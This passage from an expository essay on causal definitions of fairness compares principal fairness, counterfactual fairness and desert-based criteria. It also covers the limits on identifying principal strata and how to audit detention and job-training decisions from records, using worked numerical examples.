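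The choice of baseline is also less natural for some decisions than for others. For college admission, Nilforoshan and colleagues condition on Y(1), whether an applicant would graduate if admitted. This choice can greatly affect the result. If an auditor conditioned on Y(1) in the detention table, the judge would almost pass. Among people who would offend if detained, the rate is 71% in both groups, and among everyone else it is 34% in Group A and 33% in Group B.

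### Changing the person's race instead of the decision

Nilforoshan and colleagues sort causal definitions of fairness into two families. The first concerns how different decisions would affect a person, and includes principal fairness and counterfactual equalized odds. The second concerns how a different race or sex would affect the decision, which they connect with the legal idea of disparate treatment. Counterfactual fairness is the best-known definition in this second family.

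Let D(a) be the decision a person would receive if the protected attribute had the value a. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to an individual if its probability would be the same had she belonged to another group, with everything that depends on her group changing accordingly. Imai and Jiang use a simpler version for the whole population:

Pr(D(a) = 1) = Pr(D(a′) = 1) for any two values a and a′.

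This version is weaker, since people who would gain from a change of race could offset others who would lose.

Leaving race out of a rule is not enough to make it fair. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, an insurer wants to charge aggressive drivers more but cannot observe aggression. Aggressive drivers tend to prefer red cars. Members of one race also tend to prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. If the insurer sets prices by colour alone, it overcharges them. In a simple linear model, the insurer can fix this by using race as well as colour, which separates the effect of race on the preference from the effect of aggression.

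Omitting the attribute does work when it has no effect on the rule's other inputs. But a rule that ignores the attribute, as Imai and Jiang note, can be counterfactually fair and still fail principal fairness. In the following artificial example, the two criteria give opposite verdicts. The rule is

D = 1 if 2.5X − A ≥ 1,

where A is 0 or 1. Let X be something settled before A, as parents' circumstances are settled before a child's race. Suppose that X is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that a person's chance of having A = 1 is equal to X. Suppose also that, within each group, X is unrelated to the strata.

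The rule detains people with A = 0 if X is at least 0.4, and people with A = 1 if X is at least 0.8. High values of X are more common in the second group. The share of people at or above a value x is (1 − x)² when A = 0 and 1 − x² when A = 1, so the detention rates are

A = 0: (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36

A = 1: 1 − 0.8² = 0.36.

Since X is unrelated to the strata within each group, these rates apply in every stratum, and the rule satisfies principal fairness.

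The rule is not counterfactually fair. For anyone with X between 0.4 and 0.8, the decision depends entirely on A. The rule would detain 60% of the population if everyone had A = 0 and 20% if everyone had A = 1.

Now drop A, so that the rule becomes D = 1 if 2.5X ≥ 1. The threshold is 0.4 for everyone, and changing a person's group would never change the decision. But the detention rate for people with A = 1 rises to 1 − 0.4² = 0.84, while the rate for people with A = 0 stays at 0.36. The two verdicts are reversed:

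| Rule | Rate in each stratum, A = 1 | Rate in each stratum, A = 0 | Rate if everyone had A = 1 | Rate if everyone had A = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses A | 36% | 36% | 20% | 60% |
| Ignores A | 84% | 36% | 60% | 60% |

Kusner and colleagues argue that the causes of a protected attribute should normally be protected too. If race is protected, for example, a mother's race should be as well. If X were protected in the second row, the rule that ignores A would no longer be counterfactually fair, because it depends directly on X. The first row would still show that principal fairness does not imply counterfactual fairness.

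The second row is also a counterexample to the claim that counterfactual fairness is more or less the same as overall parity. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argued for this claim in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*. In the models they considered, nothing causes the protected attribute, and the background factors behind a counterfactually fair decision are independent of it, so the decision must have equal rates across groups. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves a similar result for a model of university admissions without confounding. In the example above, however, X causes A, and a counterfactually fair rule produces rates of 84% and 36%.

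Rosenblatt and Witter also argued the converse, that any rule with equal rates can be made counterfactually fair with a trivial modification. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, replied that they treat a mathematical construct as if it were a real cause. Silva, who co-wrote *Counterfactual Fairness*, gives a counterexample in which each person's score is measured relative to others in the same group. Similarly, a college that admitted the top tenth of women and the top tenth of men on a test would have equal admission rates. But whether a particular woman would also have got in as a man depends on where she would have ranked among men, and no experiment could establish how closely people's actual ranks match the ranks they would have had as the other sex.

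It is also hard to say what it means to change someone's race. Nilforoshan and colleagues note that researchers can sometimes avoid this problem by changing only the decision-maker's perception of race, for example by putting a different name on a job application. This works for an employer reading a form, but it helps much less with a judge who sees a person's whole criminal record, parts of which might have been different if the person had been of another race.

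Coston and colleagues object that counterfactual fairness can hurt the people it is meant to protect. Their example is a girl who is likely to fail an exam because her parents and earlier teachers gave her less support than they would have given a boy. Had she been a boy, she would not have needed a tutor, so a school applying counterfactual fairness would not give her one. Principal fairness considers her actual situation. If she would pass with a tutor and fail without one, she should have the same chance of getting a tutor as a boy for whom that is also true.

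### When the criteria agree

If the protected attribute is unrelated to the strata, so that both groups have the same mix of them, principal fairness implies overall parity, calibration and accuracy. With the same mix and the same detention rate in each stratum, the groups have the same proportions of detained and released people in every stratum. A person's stratum and decision together determine the recorded outcome, so both groups' court records contain the same proportions of each decision and outcome, and comparing those records will show no gap between the groups.

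Identical records do not by themselves guarantee principal fairness. Suppose that each group has 100 people in each of the four strata, and the judge detains:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | 50 | 60 |
| Preventable | 50 | 40 |
| Backlash | 50 | 40 |
| Safe | 50 | 60 |

In each group, 100 of the 200 detainees offend, as do 100 of the 200 released people. All three statistical criteria therefore hold, but the judge violates principal fairness because the two groups' detention rates differ by 10 percentage points within every stratum.

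Monotonicity rules this out. Without a backlash stratum, each group has three unknown detention rates. The four cells in its records have shares that add up to 100%, so three of those shares are independent. Once the mix of strata is fixed, those three shares determine the rates, so two groups with the same mix and the same records must have the same rates. Principal fairness is therefore equivalent to the three statistical criteria together when the attribute is unrelated to the strata and monotonicity holds. Even under these conditions, it is not equivalent to accuracy alone. The judge who passed the accuracy test had groups with identical mixes and no backlash arrestees, but still treated preventable arrestees differently.

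That judge's two groups had the same mix of strata, but 25% of Group A offended and only 10% of Group B did, because he had detained more of Group B's preventable arrestees. An equal mix of strata therefore does not guarantee an equal rate of recorded offending, which is the condition that usually appears in discussions of the conflict between statistical criteria.

Past injustice often leaves groups with different mixes of principal strata, but the same reasoning applies among people who share characteristics W, if the attribute and the strata are independent given W. Conditional principal fairness then implies the conditional versions of the three statistical criteria, and with monotonicity it is equivalent to them. The criteria may still fail for the population as a whole, because the groups can differ in W.

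An auditor who has only court records therefore can't tell what caused a gap on one of the statistical criteria. The groups may have different mixes of strata, the judge may be treating similar people differently, or both may be true. The auditor needs some estimate of the strata to distinguish these explanations.

### Comparing decisions with what people deserve

Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026), in *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, propose a criterion that, unlike those so far, depends on what the right decision would have been. They suppose that each person has a "desert decision", D*, which is the decision they deserve for their actions, efforts or abilities. The degree of unfairness is Pr(D ≠ D*), the share of people who do not get the decision they deserve.

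Nobody observes D*, so the method needs strong assumptions. It assumes that, among people with the same relevant characteristics, the deserved decision does not depend on the protected attribute. It also assumes that decision-makers never favour an undeserving member of the disadvantaged group or turn down a deserving member of the advantaged group. Finally, it needs a recorded variable that helps predict what people deserve but does not influence how much discrimination they face.

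Zhang and colleagues apply this to an experiment in which researchers answered job advertisements with 4,870 fictitious résumés, giving each a black- or white-sounding name at random. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of the others. The estimated degree of unfairness is 1.6% (95% confidence interval 0.85% to 2.4%). A simpler calculation gives almost the same figure. If employers made the right decision about every applicant with a white-sounding name, the 3.2-point gap is the share of applicants with black-sounding names who deserved a callback and didn't get one. Applicants with black-sounding names were half of the sample, so this is about 1.6% of all applicants. In one cluster of between 100 and 200 applicants, almost all seeking jobs as sales representatives, the estimated chance that an employer would reject a deserving applicant with a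 black-sounding name was around 60%.

The assumption about advantaged applicants is hard to believe if taken literally, because busy employers surely overlook some good candidates with white-sounding names. Zhang and colleagues report that mild or moderate violations of their assumptions make little difference to the estimate, but severe ones can change it substantially. They also accept that some readers may find the desert decision "metaphysical or unverifiable". No future event would reveal what someone deserved, whereas a stratum consists of two facts about what a person would do, one under each decision, and we can observe only one of them once the decision is made.

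### The question behind each criterion

The criteria give different verdicts on the same judge largely because they answer different questions:

| Criterion | Question | Judge in the detention table |
|---|---|---|
| Overall parity | Does the judge detain the same share of each group? | Fails |
| Calibration | After the same decision, do the groups offend at the same rate? | Fails |
| Accuracy (equalized odds) | Among people with the same recorded outcome, are detention rates equal? | Fails for offenders, passes for non-offenders |
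| Counterfactual equalized odds | Among people who would behave alike if released, are detention rates equal? | Fails |
| Principal fairness | Among people who would behave alike under each decision, are detention rates equal? | Passes |
| Counterfactual fairness | Would a person's chance of detention change if his race were different? | Unknown without a causal model of race |
| Desert decision | How often does the decision differ from the one the person deserves? | Unknown without a standard of desert |

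## What the data cannot show about stratum membership

An arrestee's court record gives the judge's decision and one of his two potential outcomes. That rules out two of the four strata and leaves two. A man who offended in jail has Y(1) = 1, so he is either risky or backlash, depending on what he would have done at home. Every combination of decision and outcome has the same ambiguity. In Group A of Imai and Jiang's detention table, the mixtures are:

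| Court record | What it reveals | Possible strata | People in Group A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detained, new offence | Y(1) = 1 | Risky or backlash | 120 + 30 = 150 |
| Detained, no new offence | Y(1) = 0 | Preventable or safe | 70 + 30 = 100 |
| Released, new offence | Y(0) = 1 | Risky or preventable | 30 + 70 = 100 |
| Released, no new offence | Y(0) = 0 | Backlash or safe | 30 + 120 = 150 |

Drug trials have the same difficulty. *Handling rescue therapy in myasthenia gravis clinical trials* sorts patients by whether they would need rescue therapy on the new drug and on the control treatment. A control patient who does not need rescue therapy may be someone who would not need it on either treatment, or someone who would need it only on the new drug.

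### One set of records, two verdicts

An auditor sees only the totals in the last column. Suppose 100 of the 150 detained offenders in Group A are risky and 50 are backlash, instead of 120 and 30. The court's files would be identical, because the 20 people whose labels change would have acted differently only if released, and the judge detained them.

The judge's detention rates do change, to 77% of risky arrestees (100 of 130) and 62.5% of backlash arrestees (50 of 80). In Group B the rates are still 80% and 50%. The same records are therefore consistent with both a fair judge and an unfair one.

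Records alone also can't prove that a judge is unfair, because any set of records is compatible with perfect fairness. Suppose every detained offender is backlash, every detained non-offender is preventable, every released offender is risky and every released non-offender is safe. The judge then detains all the backlash and preventable arrestees and nobody else, whatever their race. This assignment is far-fetched but consistent with the records.

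### What a perfect trial leaves open

A randomized trial supplies something that the court's files lack, which is the average outcome of similar people under each decision. Suppose that an employment office gives out training places by lottery, and that 60% of people find work with a place and 40% without one. The people who succeed with a place are those who are helped and those who always succeed. The people who succeed without one are those who are harmed and those who always succeed. So

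helped + always succeeds = 60%

harmed + always succeeds = 40%.

Subtracting the second line from the first, the helped outnumber the harmed by 20 points. Nothing fixes the size of either stratum. Write λ for the share harmed. The share helped is then 20% + λ, and the other two strata each have a share of 40% − λ. No share can be negative, so λ can be anything from 0% to 40%:

| | Helped | Harmed | Always succeeds | Never succeeds |
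|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0% | 20% | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| λ = 20% | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| λ = 40% | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0% |

The course harms no one in the top row, but in the bottom row it determines whether each person gets a job, and two people in five would miss out on one by taking it. Both rows give the same trial results, and a larger trial would only measure the 60% and the 40% more precisely.

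Plecko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control*, use the same free parameter to prove that neither observational nor experimental data identify principal fairness. Let m₁ and m₀ be the success rates with and without the benefit, with m₁ at least as large as m₀. They imagine people spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1 and cut the line into four stretches:

- always succeeds: m₀ − λ
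- helped: m₁ − m₀ + λ
- harmed: λ
- never succeeds: 1 − m₁ − λ

Changing λ moves the cuts without altering m₁, m₀ or the share of people who receive the benefit. It can take any value from 0 to the smaller of m₀ and 1 − m₁. (Readers who check the proof should note that it writes each pair of outcomes in the opposite order, and leaves out the m₀ limit, which the paper's later bounds supply.)

This result qualifies Imai and Jiang's claim that principal fairness has an advantage over counterfactual fairness because it "can be evaluated under the widely used unconfoundedness assumption". A randomized trial guarantees unconfoundedness but does not determine λ. Their formulas for an audit also assume monotonicity, which sets λ to zero for a benefit.

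Kawakami and Tian (2026), in *Identification and Bounding of Joint Expectation over Potential Outcomes*, describe what would have to be true at each end of the range. At λ = 0, people keep their order, so anyone who would do better than another person without the benefit would do at least as well as that person with it. This is plausible when the two options differ only in dose or length. At the maximum, the order reverses, as might happen if a remedial course suited weak students and held back strong ones. Most programmes presumably lie in between.

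### A trial of detention

The same freedom affects the judge's detention rates. Imagine a trial that detained or released people like those in Group A at random. It would show that 42% offend if detained and 58% if released. The relabelling above would not survive this, because it lowers the second figure to 54%. But an auditor could restore the 58% by moving another 20 people, all detained non-offenders, from safe to preventable:

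| Stratum | Group A, original labels | Group A, new labels | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 120 of 150 (80%) | 100 of 130 (77%) | 80% |
| Preventable | 70 of 140 (50%) | 90 of 160 (56%) | 50% |
| Backlash | 30 of 60 (50%) | 50 of 80 (62.5%) | 50% |
| Safe | 30 of 150 (20%) | 10 of 130 (8%) | 20% |

Both versions of Group A fit the court's records and the trial.

The trial does put limits on the rates. It implies that 290 of the 500 people in Group A would offend if released. The records contain 100 released offenders, so the other 190 must be among the 250 detainees. Of those detainees, 150 did offend in jail. Since 150 and 190 total 90 more than 250, at least 90 detainees would offend either way, and at most 150 would. By similar arithmetic, between 0 and 60 of the released people are risky. The detention rate for risky members of Group A therefore lies between 60% (90 of 150) and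 100% (150 of 150).

For Group B the range is 50% to 100%. The true gap between the groups is zero, but the data are consistent with a gap of up to 50 points against Group A or 40 points against Group B. If one group's range lay entirely above the other's, though, an auditor could conclude that the judge was unfair without knowing anyone's stratum.

### Narrowing the range with covariates

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, studies the share of people harmed by a change, with website experiments among the examples. If half of the users shown the old version of a page click, and half of those shown the new version click, the change may have affected nobody. Or it may have caused half of users to click who otherwise wouldn't have, and stopped the other half from clicking.

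Covariates help narrow the range because the limits apply separately to each group of people with the same recorded characteristics. Let m₁(x) and m₀(x) be the success rates with and without the benefit among people with characteristics x. The share harmed among them is at least m₀(x) − m₁(x), or zero if that is negative, and at most the smaller of m₀(x) and 1 − m₁(x). Averaging these limits over everyone gives the narrowest range the data allow for the overall share harmed.

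Suppose that half of the applicants in the training lottery have work experience and half do not:

| | Find work with training | Find work without | Share harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 90% | 20% | 0% to 10% |
| Inexperienced | 30% | 60% | 30% to 60% |
| Everyone, using experience | 60% | 40% | 15% to 35% |
| Everyone, ignoring experience | 60% | 40% | 0% to 40% |

The office now knows that at least 15% of applicants would have a job without the course but not with it, although the course raises employment overall. The proof comes entirely from the inexperienced half of applicants, whose employment the course lowers on average.

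The obvious response is to train only the experienced applicants. Kallus shows that when a rule gives each kind of person the decision with the better average outcome, no data can prove that anyone would have done better under the other decision. Even so, up to 20% of the applicants here might have done better with the opposite decision.

The range shrinks to a single value only if, for practically every kind of person, the outcome is certain under at least one of the two decisions. Detention would meet this condition if nobody could offend in jail. Job training cannot meet it, because no list of recorded characteristics predicts perfectly who will find work.

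Kallus applies the method to a French experiment in which jobseekers received standard benefits, public counselling or private counselling. Moving everyone from private to public counselling would slightly raise the share in work within six months. Without covariates, the data are consistent with the switch harming nobody. With covariates, the lower limit on the share harmed is above zero even after allowing for sampling error, which shows that the switch would harm some people despite the small average benefit. The range of possible values is still wide because the covariates are not very informative.

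More recent work extends these limits to graded outcomes. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that offered poor families vouchers to move to less poor neighbourhoods. Earlier studies had found that moving improved adults' mental health on average, but Yan and colleagues estimate that the offer left between 34% and 48% of adults with more psychological distress than they would have had without it, or between 31% and 52% with sampling error included.

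Those figures count any worsening as harm, however slight. They also depend heavily on the method, since a simpler estimator gave 13% to 64% on the same data. The newer estimator was more accurate in simulations, which is a reason to prefer it but not to treat 34% as a firm minimum. When Yan and colleagues tried to isolate the harm that came through changes in neighbourhood poverty, the range was 4% to 94%, which is too wide to tell us much.

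Dividing people into finer subgroups does not show which individuals lose out. Two people with the same recorded characteristics can have different pairs of outcomes, so even a subgroup with a negative average effect may include many people who gain.

### Do the strata exist?

The discussion so far has assumed that each person has a pair of potential outcomes, even though nobody can see both. Dawid and Didelez (2012), in *Imagine a Can Opener*, doubt that the pair exists in most applications. Their title comes from an old joke about a mathematician stranded on a desert island with tinned tuna, who solves the problem by imagining a can opener. In their view, researchers who use principal strata similarly invent a characteristic that would make the analysis easy.

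Dawid and Didelez accept that strata make sense when a person's measurable characteristics determine both outcomes in advance. A complete enough list of facts about a jobseeker would then predict, without error, whether she would find work with the course and whether she would find it without. They think such cases are rare. Otherwise, one can only assume that every person has such a pair of outcomes, even if no measurement could ever reveal it, and they regard strata of that kind as meaningless.

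An economist's ideal agent has fixed preferences and always picks the best option, so anyone who knew those preferences could say in advance whether he would take an assigned drug. But a psychologist's subjects often say they will do one thing and then do another. Dawid and Didelez argue that for such people it makes no sense to ask who is a complier, or what the treatment does for compliers.

Their examples concern intermediate variables such as taking a drug, but the argument applies equally to strata formed from the outcome itself. They are right that the pairs are untestable, because no trial could tell the two versions of Group A apart. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* similarly objects that effects within strata concern an unknown part of the population, which may be small or empty, and that estimating them requires assumptions no real experiment could refute.

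An untestable claim may still be meaningful. Courts routinely ask whether a patient would have lived if the doctor had not been negligent, and they don't usually think the question lacks an answer because nobody can rerun the operation. Still, an auditor who relies on strata should tell her readers plainly which conclusions come from the data and which come from assumptions about each person's pair of potential outcomes.

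Pearl (2011), in *Principal Stratification*, raises a different objection, to researchers who study effects within strata only because the framework permits nothing else. For instance, a researcher may want to know how a grandfather's income affects a child's education other than through the father's education. The framework can answer only for families in which the grandfather's income made no difference to the father's education. Pearl is content to classify people by how they would respond, and helped develop such classifications in the 1990s. Pearl accepts strata as a tool for answering a question about the whole population, and also as the goal, as when researchers want the effect on patients who would survive either way.

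Gilbert, Hudgens and Wolfson (2011), who use the method, reply in *Commentary on "Principal Stratification -- a Goal or a Tool?" by Judea Pearl* that some stratum effects of vaccines on people who become infected are of scientific interest in their own right. They concede that another stratum measure, used to judge whether an immune response can stand in for protection, is only a useful guide for choosing what to measure in early trials.

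The disagreement continued at a panel recorded in *University of Pennsylvania 11th annual conference on statistical issues in clinical trials*. Devan Mehrotra, who had used the method for the main analysis of a landmark trial, defended it. Mehrotra's example was a vaccine's effect on the amount of virus in people who would catch HIV whether or not they were vaccinated. Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen objected that nobody knows who those people are, or who they would be in the next population.

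Principal fairness uses strata to define the question, a use Pearl allows. But he also warns that membership can change with conditions, since people who comply in a study may not comply outside it. An old audit may therefore describe strata whose members have since changed.

### If outcomes are partly chance

Whether a jobseeker finds work surely depends partly on luck. Suppose an office gives training places to 80% of the applicants who are certain to find work with training and certain not to without it, and to 20% of everyone else. Groups A and B each have 100 applicants of the first kind. Group A also has 100 people with a 50% chance of finding work whether or not they are trained, and Group B has 100 with no chance either way.

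Whether the office is fair depends on how luck with the course relates to luck without it. If a suitable vacancy either comes up or does not, regardless of the course, then 50 of the uncertain people in Group A always succeed, 50 never succeed, and none are helped. The office gives places to 80% of the helped stratum and 20% of the "never succeeds" stratum in both groups. Only Group A has people who always succeed, so the groups cannot be compared in that stratum, and the office is fair in this case.

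Now suppose that taking the course changes where people are and whom they meet, so that their luck with it is unrelated to their luck without it. The 100 uncertain people then divide evenly among the four strata, apart from chance. The helped stratum in Group A gains 25 people, of whom 5 get places:

Group A: (80 + 5) / (100 + 25) = 68%

Group B: 80 / 100 = 80%.

The office now fails by 12 points, although nobody's chances of finding work have changed and any trial would give the same results as before. If Dawid and Didelez are right, there is no fact about which version is correct, or about whether this office satisfies principal fairness.

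What remains is each person's pair of chances. Let p₁ and p₀ be a person's chances of success with and without the benefit. A requirement in the same spirit would be

Pr(D | p₁, p₀, A) = Pr(D | p₁, p₀),

so that people whose chances the decision would affect alike are equally likely to receive it. The office meets this requirement however luck works, and if every chance were 0 or 1, the requirement would be principal fairness itself. A trial can estimate average chances for people with given characteristics without any assumption about λ, though people who look alike on paper may still have different chances. Plecko and Bareinboim go a step further and compare people only by the estimated difference between the two chances.

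Assuming monotonicity, which here means that the course never costs anyone a job, settles the question of luck. None of the people with even chances can then be in the harmed stratum. Since the course leaves their overall success rate at 50%, none can be in the helped stratum either, so the office passes.

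## Estimating fairness from records of past decisions

An auditor who accepts monotonicity still needs each protected group's success rates with and without the benefit, m₁ and m₀. If a lottery decided who got the benefit, the auditor could estimate both directly. But most offices choose whom to help, so the people who got a training place may differ from those who did not. Imai and Jiang therefore assume unconfoundedness, which means that among people with the same recorded covariates, the decision is unrelated to their potential outcomes. The auditor can then estimate both rates from the records, but the estimates may be wrong if this assumption is false.

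This section uses the example of an employment office with 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. Its files record one covariate, whether the applicant finished secondary school.

### Preparing the records and defending the assumptions

The auditor codes D = 1 for a training place and Y = 1 for a job a year later. She needs Y for every applicant, including those the office turned away. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, discuss settings where the outcome can't be observed for everyone, such as loan repayment. An office that follows up only its trainees has the same problem, because its files contain no information about m₀. The covariates, X, should describe applicants as they were before the decision, so they shouldn't include, for example, attendance on the course.

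The next assumption is monotonicity, which for training means Y(1) ≥ Y(0). Plecko and Bareinboim state the assumption in this direction and prove that it makes principal fairness identifiable. Monotonicity is easier to defend for a short evening course than for six months of full-time study.

Unconfoundedness can be written as

Pr(D = 1 | X, Y(d)) = Pr(D = 1 | X), for d = 0 and d = 1.

Imai and Jiang note that this assumption holds if X contains all the information used to make the decision, so the auditor has to find out how the office decides. Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, give the same advice for any study of this kind, and consider the assumption most credible when the factors behind the choice are well understood and recorded. It is plausible for an office that scores a standard form, but doubtful for one that relies on a caseworker's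 impression at interview.

Many real decisions are closer to the interview. Ichino and colleagues point out that the assumption would fail in the Dutch schools if teachers also considered a pupil's behaviour in class, which the data do not record. In Dane County, according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, the judge had information that the researchers did not. A police officer gave a sworn account of the incident behind each arrest, and defence lawyers sometimes added that the arrestee had a job or family nearby.

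The auditor also needs chance to play some part in who gets a place. If the office treated all applicants with the same record identically, she could not compare those who got a place with similar applicants who did not. The chance variation might come from a number of places that changes from month to month, or from caseworkers who differ in strictness, provided that neither is related to applicants' prospects.

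### From the records to the strata

The office's files show the following:

| | Applicants | Got a place | In work, with a place | In work, without a place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, finished school | 500 | 350 | 350 of 350 (100%) | 54 of 150 (36%) |
| Group A, did not finish | 500 | 100 | 40 of 100 (40%) | 96 of 400 (24%) |
| Group B, finished school | 240 | 168 | 168 of 168 (100%) | 36 of 72 (50%) |
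| Group B, did not finish | 760 | 152 | 52 of 152 (34.2%) | 64 of 608 (10.5%) |

(The figure of 100% is unrealistic, but it keeps the other numbers whole.)

The last two columns are estimates of Pr(Y = 1 | D = d, X) within each group. Unconfoundedness allows the auditor to apply them to everyone with the same record. For example, 36% of the school finishers in Group A who were refused a place found work, so she assumes that 36% of the finishers who got one would have found work without it. She then averages the rates over all members of the group, whatever decision they received:

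Group A: m₁ = (0.5 × 100%) + (0.5 × 40%) = 70%, m₀ = (0.5 × 36%) + (0.5 × 24%) = 30%

Group B: m₁ = (0.24 × 100%) + (0.76 × 34.2%) = 50%, m₀ = (0.24 × 50%) + (0.76 × 10.5%) = 20%

The raw success rate of Group A's trainees is 87% (390 of 450), much higher than 70%, because the office gave most of its places to people who had finished school.

With the harmed share set to zero, the other stratum shares follow by subtraction:

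- always succeeds: m₀, which is 30% in Group A and 20% in Group B
- helped: m₁ − m₀, which is 40% and 30%
- never succeeds: 1 − m₁, which is 30% and 50%

Imai and Jiang's Theorem 5 is the detention version of this result.

The same subtraction for one kind of applicant gives her principal scores, the probabilities that she belongs to each stratum given her covariates. A school finisher in Group A has a 64% chance of being in the helped stratum (100% − 36%), and a non-finisher has a 16% chance (40% − 24%). *Principal stratification analysis using principal scores* (Ding and Lu, 2016) develops the general theory for randomized experiments in which the strata depend on something that happens between treatment and outcome.

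Real files contain many covariates, so the auditor will need a statistical model instead of simple division. Ding and Lu fit one model with three categories, treating each person's stratum as missing data. *Implementing the principal stratum strategy for intercurrent events with survival outcomes* (2026), a tutorial for clinical trials, describes an alternative, which is to model the observed rates with and without treatment and subtract one from the other. Subtraction can produce a negative share for some kinds of people, which the three-category model cannot. This is a reason to prefer subtraction in an audit, because a negative share is a sign of a problem.

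Feller, Mealli and Miratrix (2016), in *Principal Score Methods*, find that weighting people by their scores is generally better than dividing them into subgroups. Suppose the employment office's auditor put each applicant in a single stratum, labelling every school finisher "helped" and everyone else "never succeeds". She would find that in both groups 70% of those labelled "helped" and 20% of the rest got places, and she would wrongly pass the office.

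### Award rates within each stratum

Monotonicity leaves only one possible stratum for two of the four kinds of record:

| Record | Possible strata | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place, in work | Always succeeds or helped | 390 | 220 |
| Place, not in work | Never succeeds | 60 | 100 |
| No place, in work | Always succeeds | 150 | 100 |
| No place, not in work | Helped or never succeeds | 400 | 580 |

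The office refused 150 of the 300 people in Group A who always succeed, so it gave places to the other 150, or 50%. It gave places to 60 of the 300 who never succeed, or 20%. For the helped stratum, the auditor starts from the 540 members of Group A who were in work. These include the 300 who always succeed, so the other 240 must have needed the course and got it. The helped stratum has 400 people, so its award rate is 60%.

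The table gives the general formulas beside those in Imai and Jiang's Corollary 2, which covers detention decisions. All the probabilities are within one protected group.

| Training stratum | Award rate | Detention stratum | Detention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds | 1 − Pr(D=0, Y=1) / m₀ | Safe | 1 − Pr(D=0, Y=0) / (1 − m₀) |
| Helped | (Pr(Y=1) − m₀) / (m₁ − m₀) | Preventable | (m₀ − Pr(Y=1)) / (m₀ − m₁) |
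| Never succeeds | Pr(D=1, Y=0) / (1 − m₁) | Risky | Pr(D=1, Y=1) / m₁ |

The two formulas in each row differ only in how Y is coded. In the detention version, Y = 1 is a bad outcome, so replacing Y with 1 − Y and each m with 1 − m turns one column into the other. An auditor who uses the detention formulas on the training data without this change will get an impossible share of −40% for "preventable" people in Group A.

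The results for the office are:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds | 50% | 50% |
| Helped | 60% | 40% |
| Never succeeds | 20% | 20% |
| Everyone | 45% | 32% |

The office fails principal fairness because an applicant who needs the course to find work has a 60% chance of a place if she is in Group A and a 40% chance if she is in Group B.

The cause is easy to trace. In both groups, the office gives places to 70% of school finishers and 20% of everyone else. Under unconfoundedness, an applicant's stratum can affect her chances only through her record, and 80% of the helped people in Group A finished school, compared with 40% in Group B:

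Group A: (0.8 × 70%) + (0.2 × 20%) = 60%

Group B: (0.4 × 70%) + (0.6 × 20%) = 40%

The office would therefore pass a test conditional on schooling. The same happens with any set of covariates. Once the auditor conditions on everything in X other than group membership, the strata drop out of the calculation, and she is only checking whether people with the same record receive awards at the same rate in each group.

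Imai and Jiang's proof assumes that X includes the protected attribute, and they suggest including it if there is any doubt about whether the decision-maker used it. If the auditor pooled the two groups when estimating success rates, she would treat school finishers in Group A and Group B as equally likely to succeed without training, although the files show rates of 36% and 50%. Her estimates for the helped stratum would be 64% and 34%, which overstates the gap by half. She would also find a 7-point gap among people who always succeed, where the correct estimate is zero.

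### When the audit only measures overall parity

Suppose the office had not recorded schooling, or anything else except group membership. The auditor could still use the formulas. She would take m₁ from the trainees and m₀ from the people refused:

Group A: m₁ = 390 / 450 = 86.7%, m₀ = 150 / 550 = 27.3%

Group B: m₁ = 220 / 320 = 68.8%, m₀ = 100 / 680 = 14.7%

In Group A, the award rate for the helped stratum is now (54% − 27.3%) / (86.7% − 27.3%) = 45%, the same as for those who always succeed and those who never do. In Group B, the rate is 32% in all three strata. These rates equal the groups' overall award rates.

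This isn't a coincidence. Write p for a group's overall award rate. Without covariates, the group's success rate is Pr(Y = 1) = p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀, so

(Pr(Y = 1) − m₀) / (m₁ − m₀) = p,

and the other two formulas reduce to p in the same way. The audit looks like a test of principal fairness, but it only tests overall parity.

The assumption itself produces this result. With no covariates, unconfoundedness means that the decision is unrelated to applicants' potential outcomes within each group, so everyone in a group had the same chance of a place. The caseworkers may have interviewed every applicant and become good at spotting those whom the course would help, but the auditor has assumed that they either lacked this skill or never acted on it.

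An audit of this kind can wrongly find bias in a fair office. In the earlier example of unequal schools, the office gave places to 80% of the applicants it could help and 10% of the rest, in both groups. Without covariates, an auditor would estimate that it gave places to 52% of the applicants it could help in Group A and 31% in Group B, and would report a bias of 21 percentage points. She would also think that the course could help 92 people in Group A, rather than 60, because 48 of the group's 52 trainees found work and she would expect the same success rate among the people refused.

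It can also make a biased office look fair. Suppose that each of two groups has 50 people whom the course would help and 50 who would not find work either way. In Group A, the office gives places to 40 of the people it would help and 10 of the others. In Group B, it gives places to 25 of each. Both groups have an overall award rate of 50%, so the auditor estimates a rate of 50% for both kinds of people in each group and finds no bias.

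Adding covariates solves the problem only if they are the right ones. Let p(X) be the award rate for people in a group with record X, and e(X) their principal score for some stratum. A version of Imai and Jiang's Theorem 6 expresses the stratum's award rate as an average of p(X), weighted by e(X). It follows that, within the group,

award rate in the stratum − overall award rate = Cov(e(X), p(X)) / (stratum's share),

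where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. In Group A, people with high scores for the helped stratum also have high award rates, and the difference is 0.06 / 0.4 = 15 points, which takes the rate from 45% to 60%. A covariate that predicts who benefits but has no bearing on who gets a place leaves the covariance at zero. So does one that influences the office but says nothing about who benefits. An auditor can have hundreds of covariates and still learn nothing beyond overall parity.

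The overall rates are therefore worth printing beside the stratum rates, as in the table of results above. If all the rates for a group are close together, either the decision-maker ignored how people would be affected, or the records do not show what the decision-maker considered. We cannot tell from the records which explanation is right.

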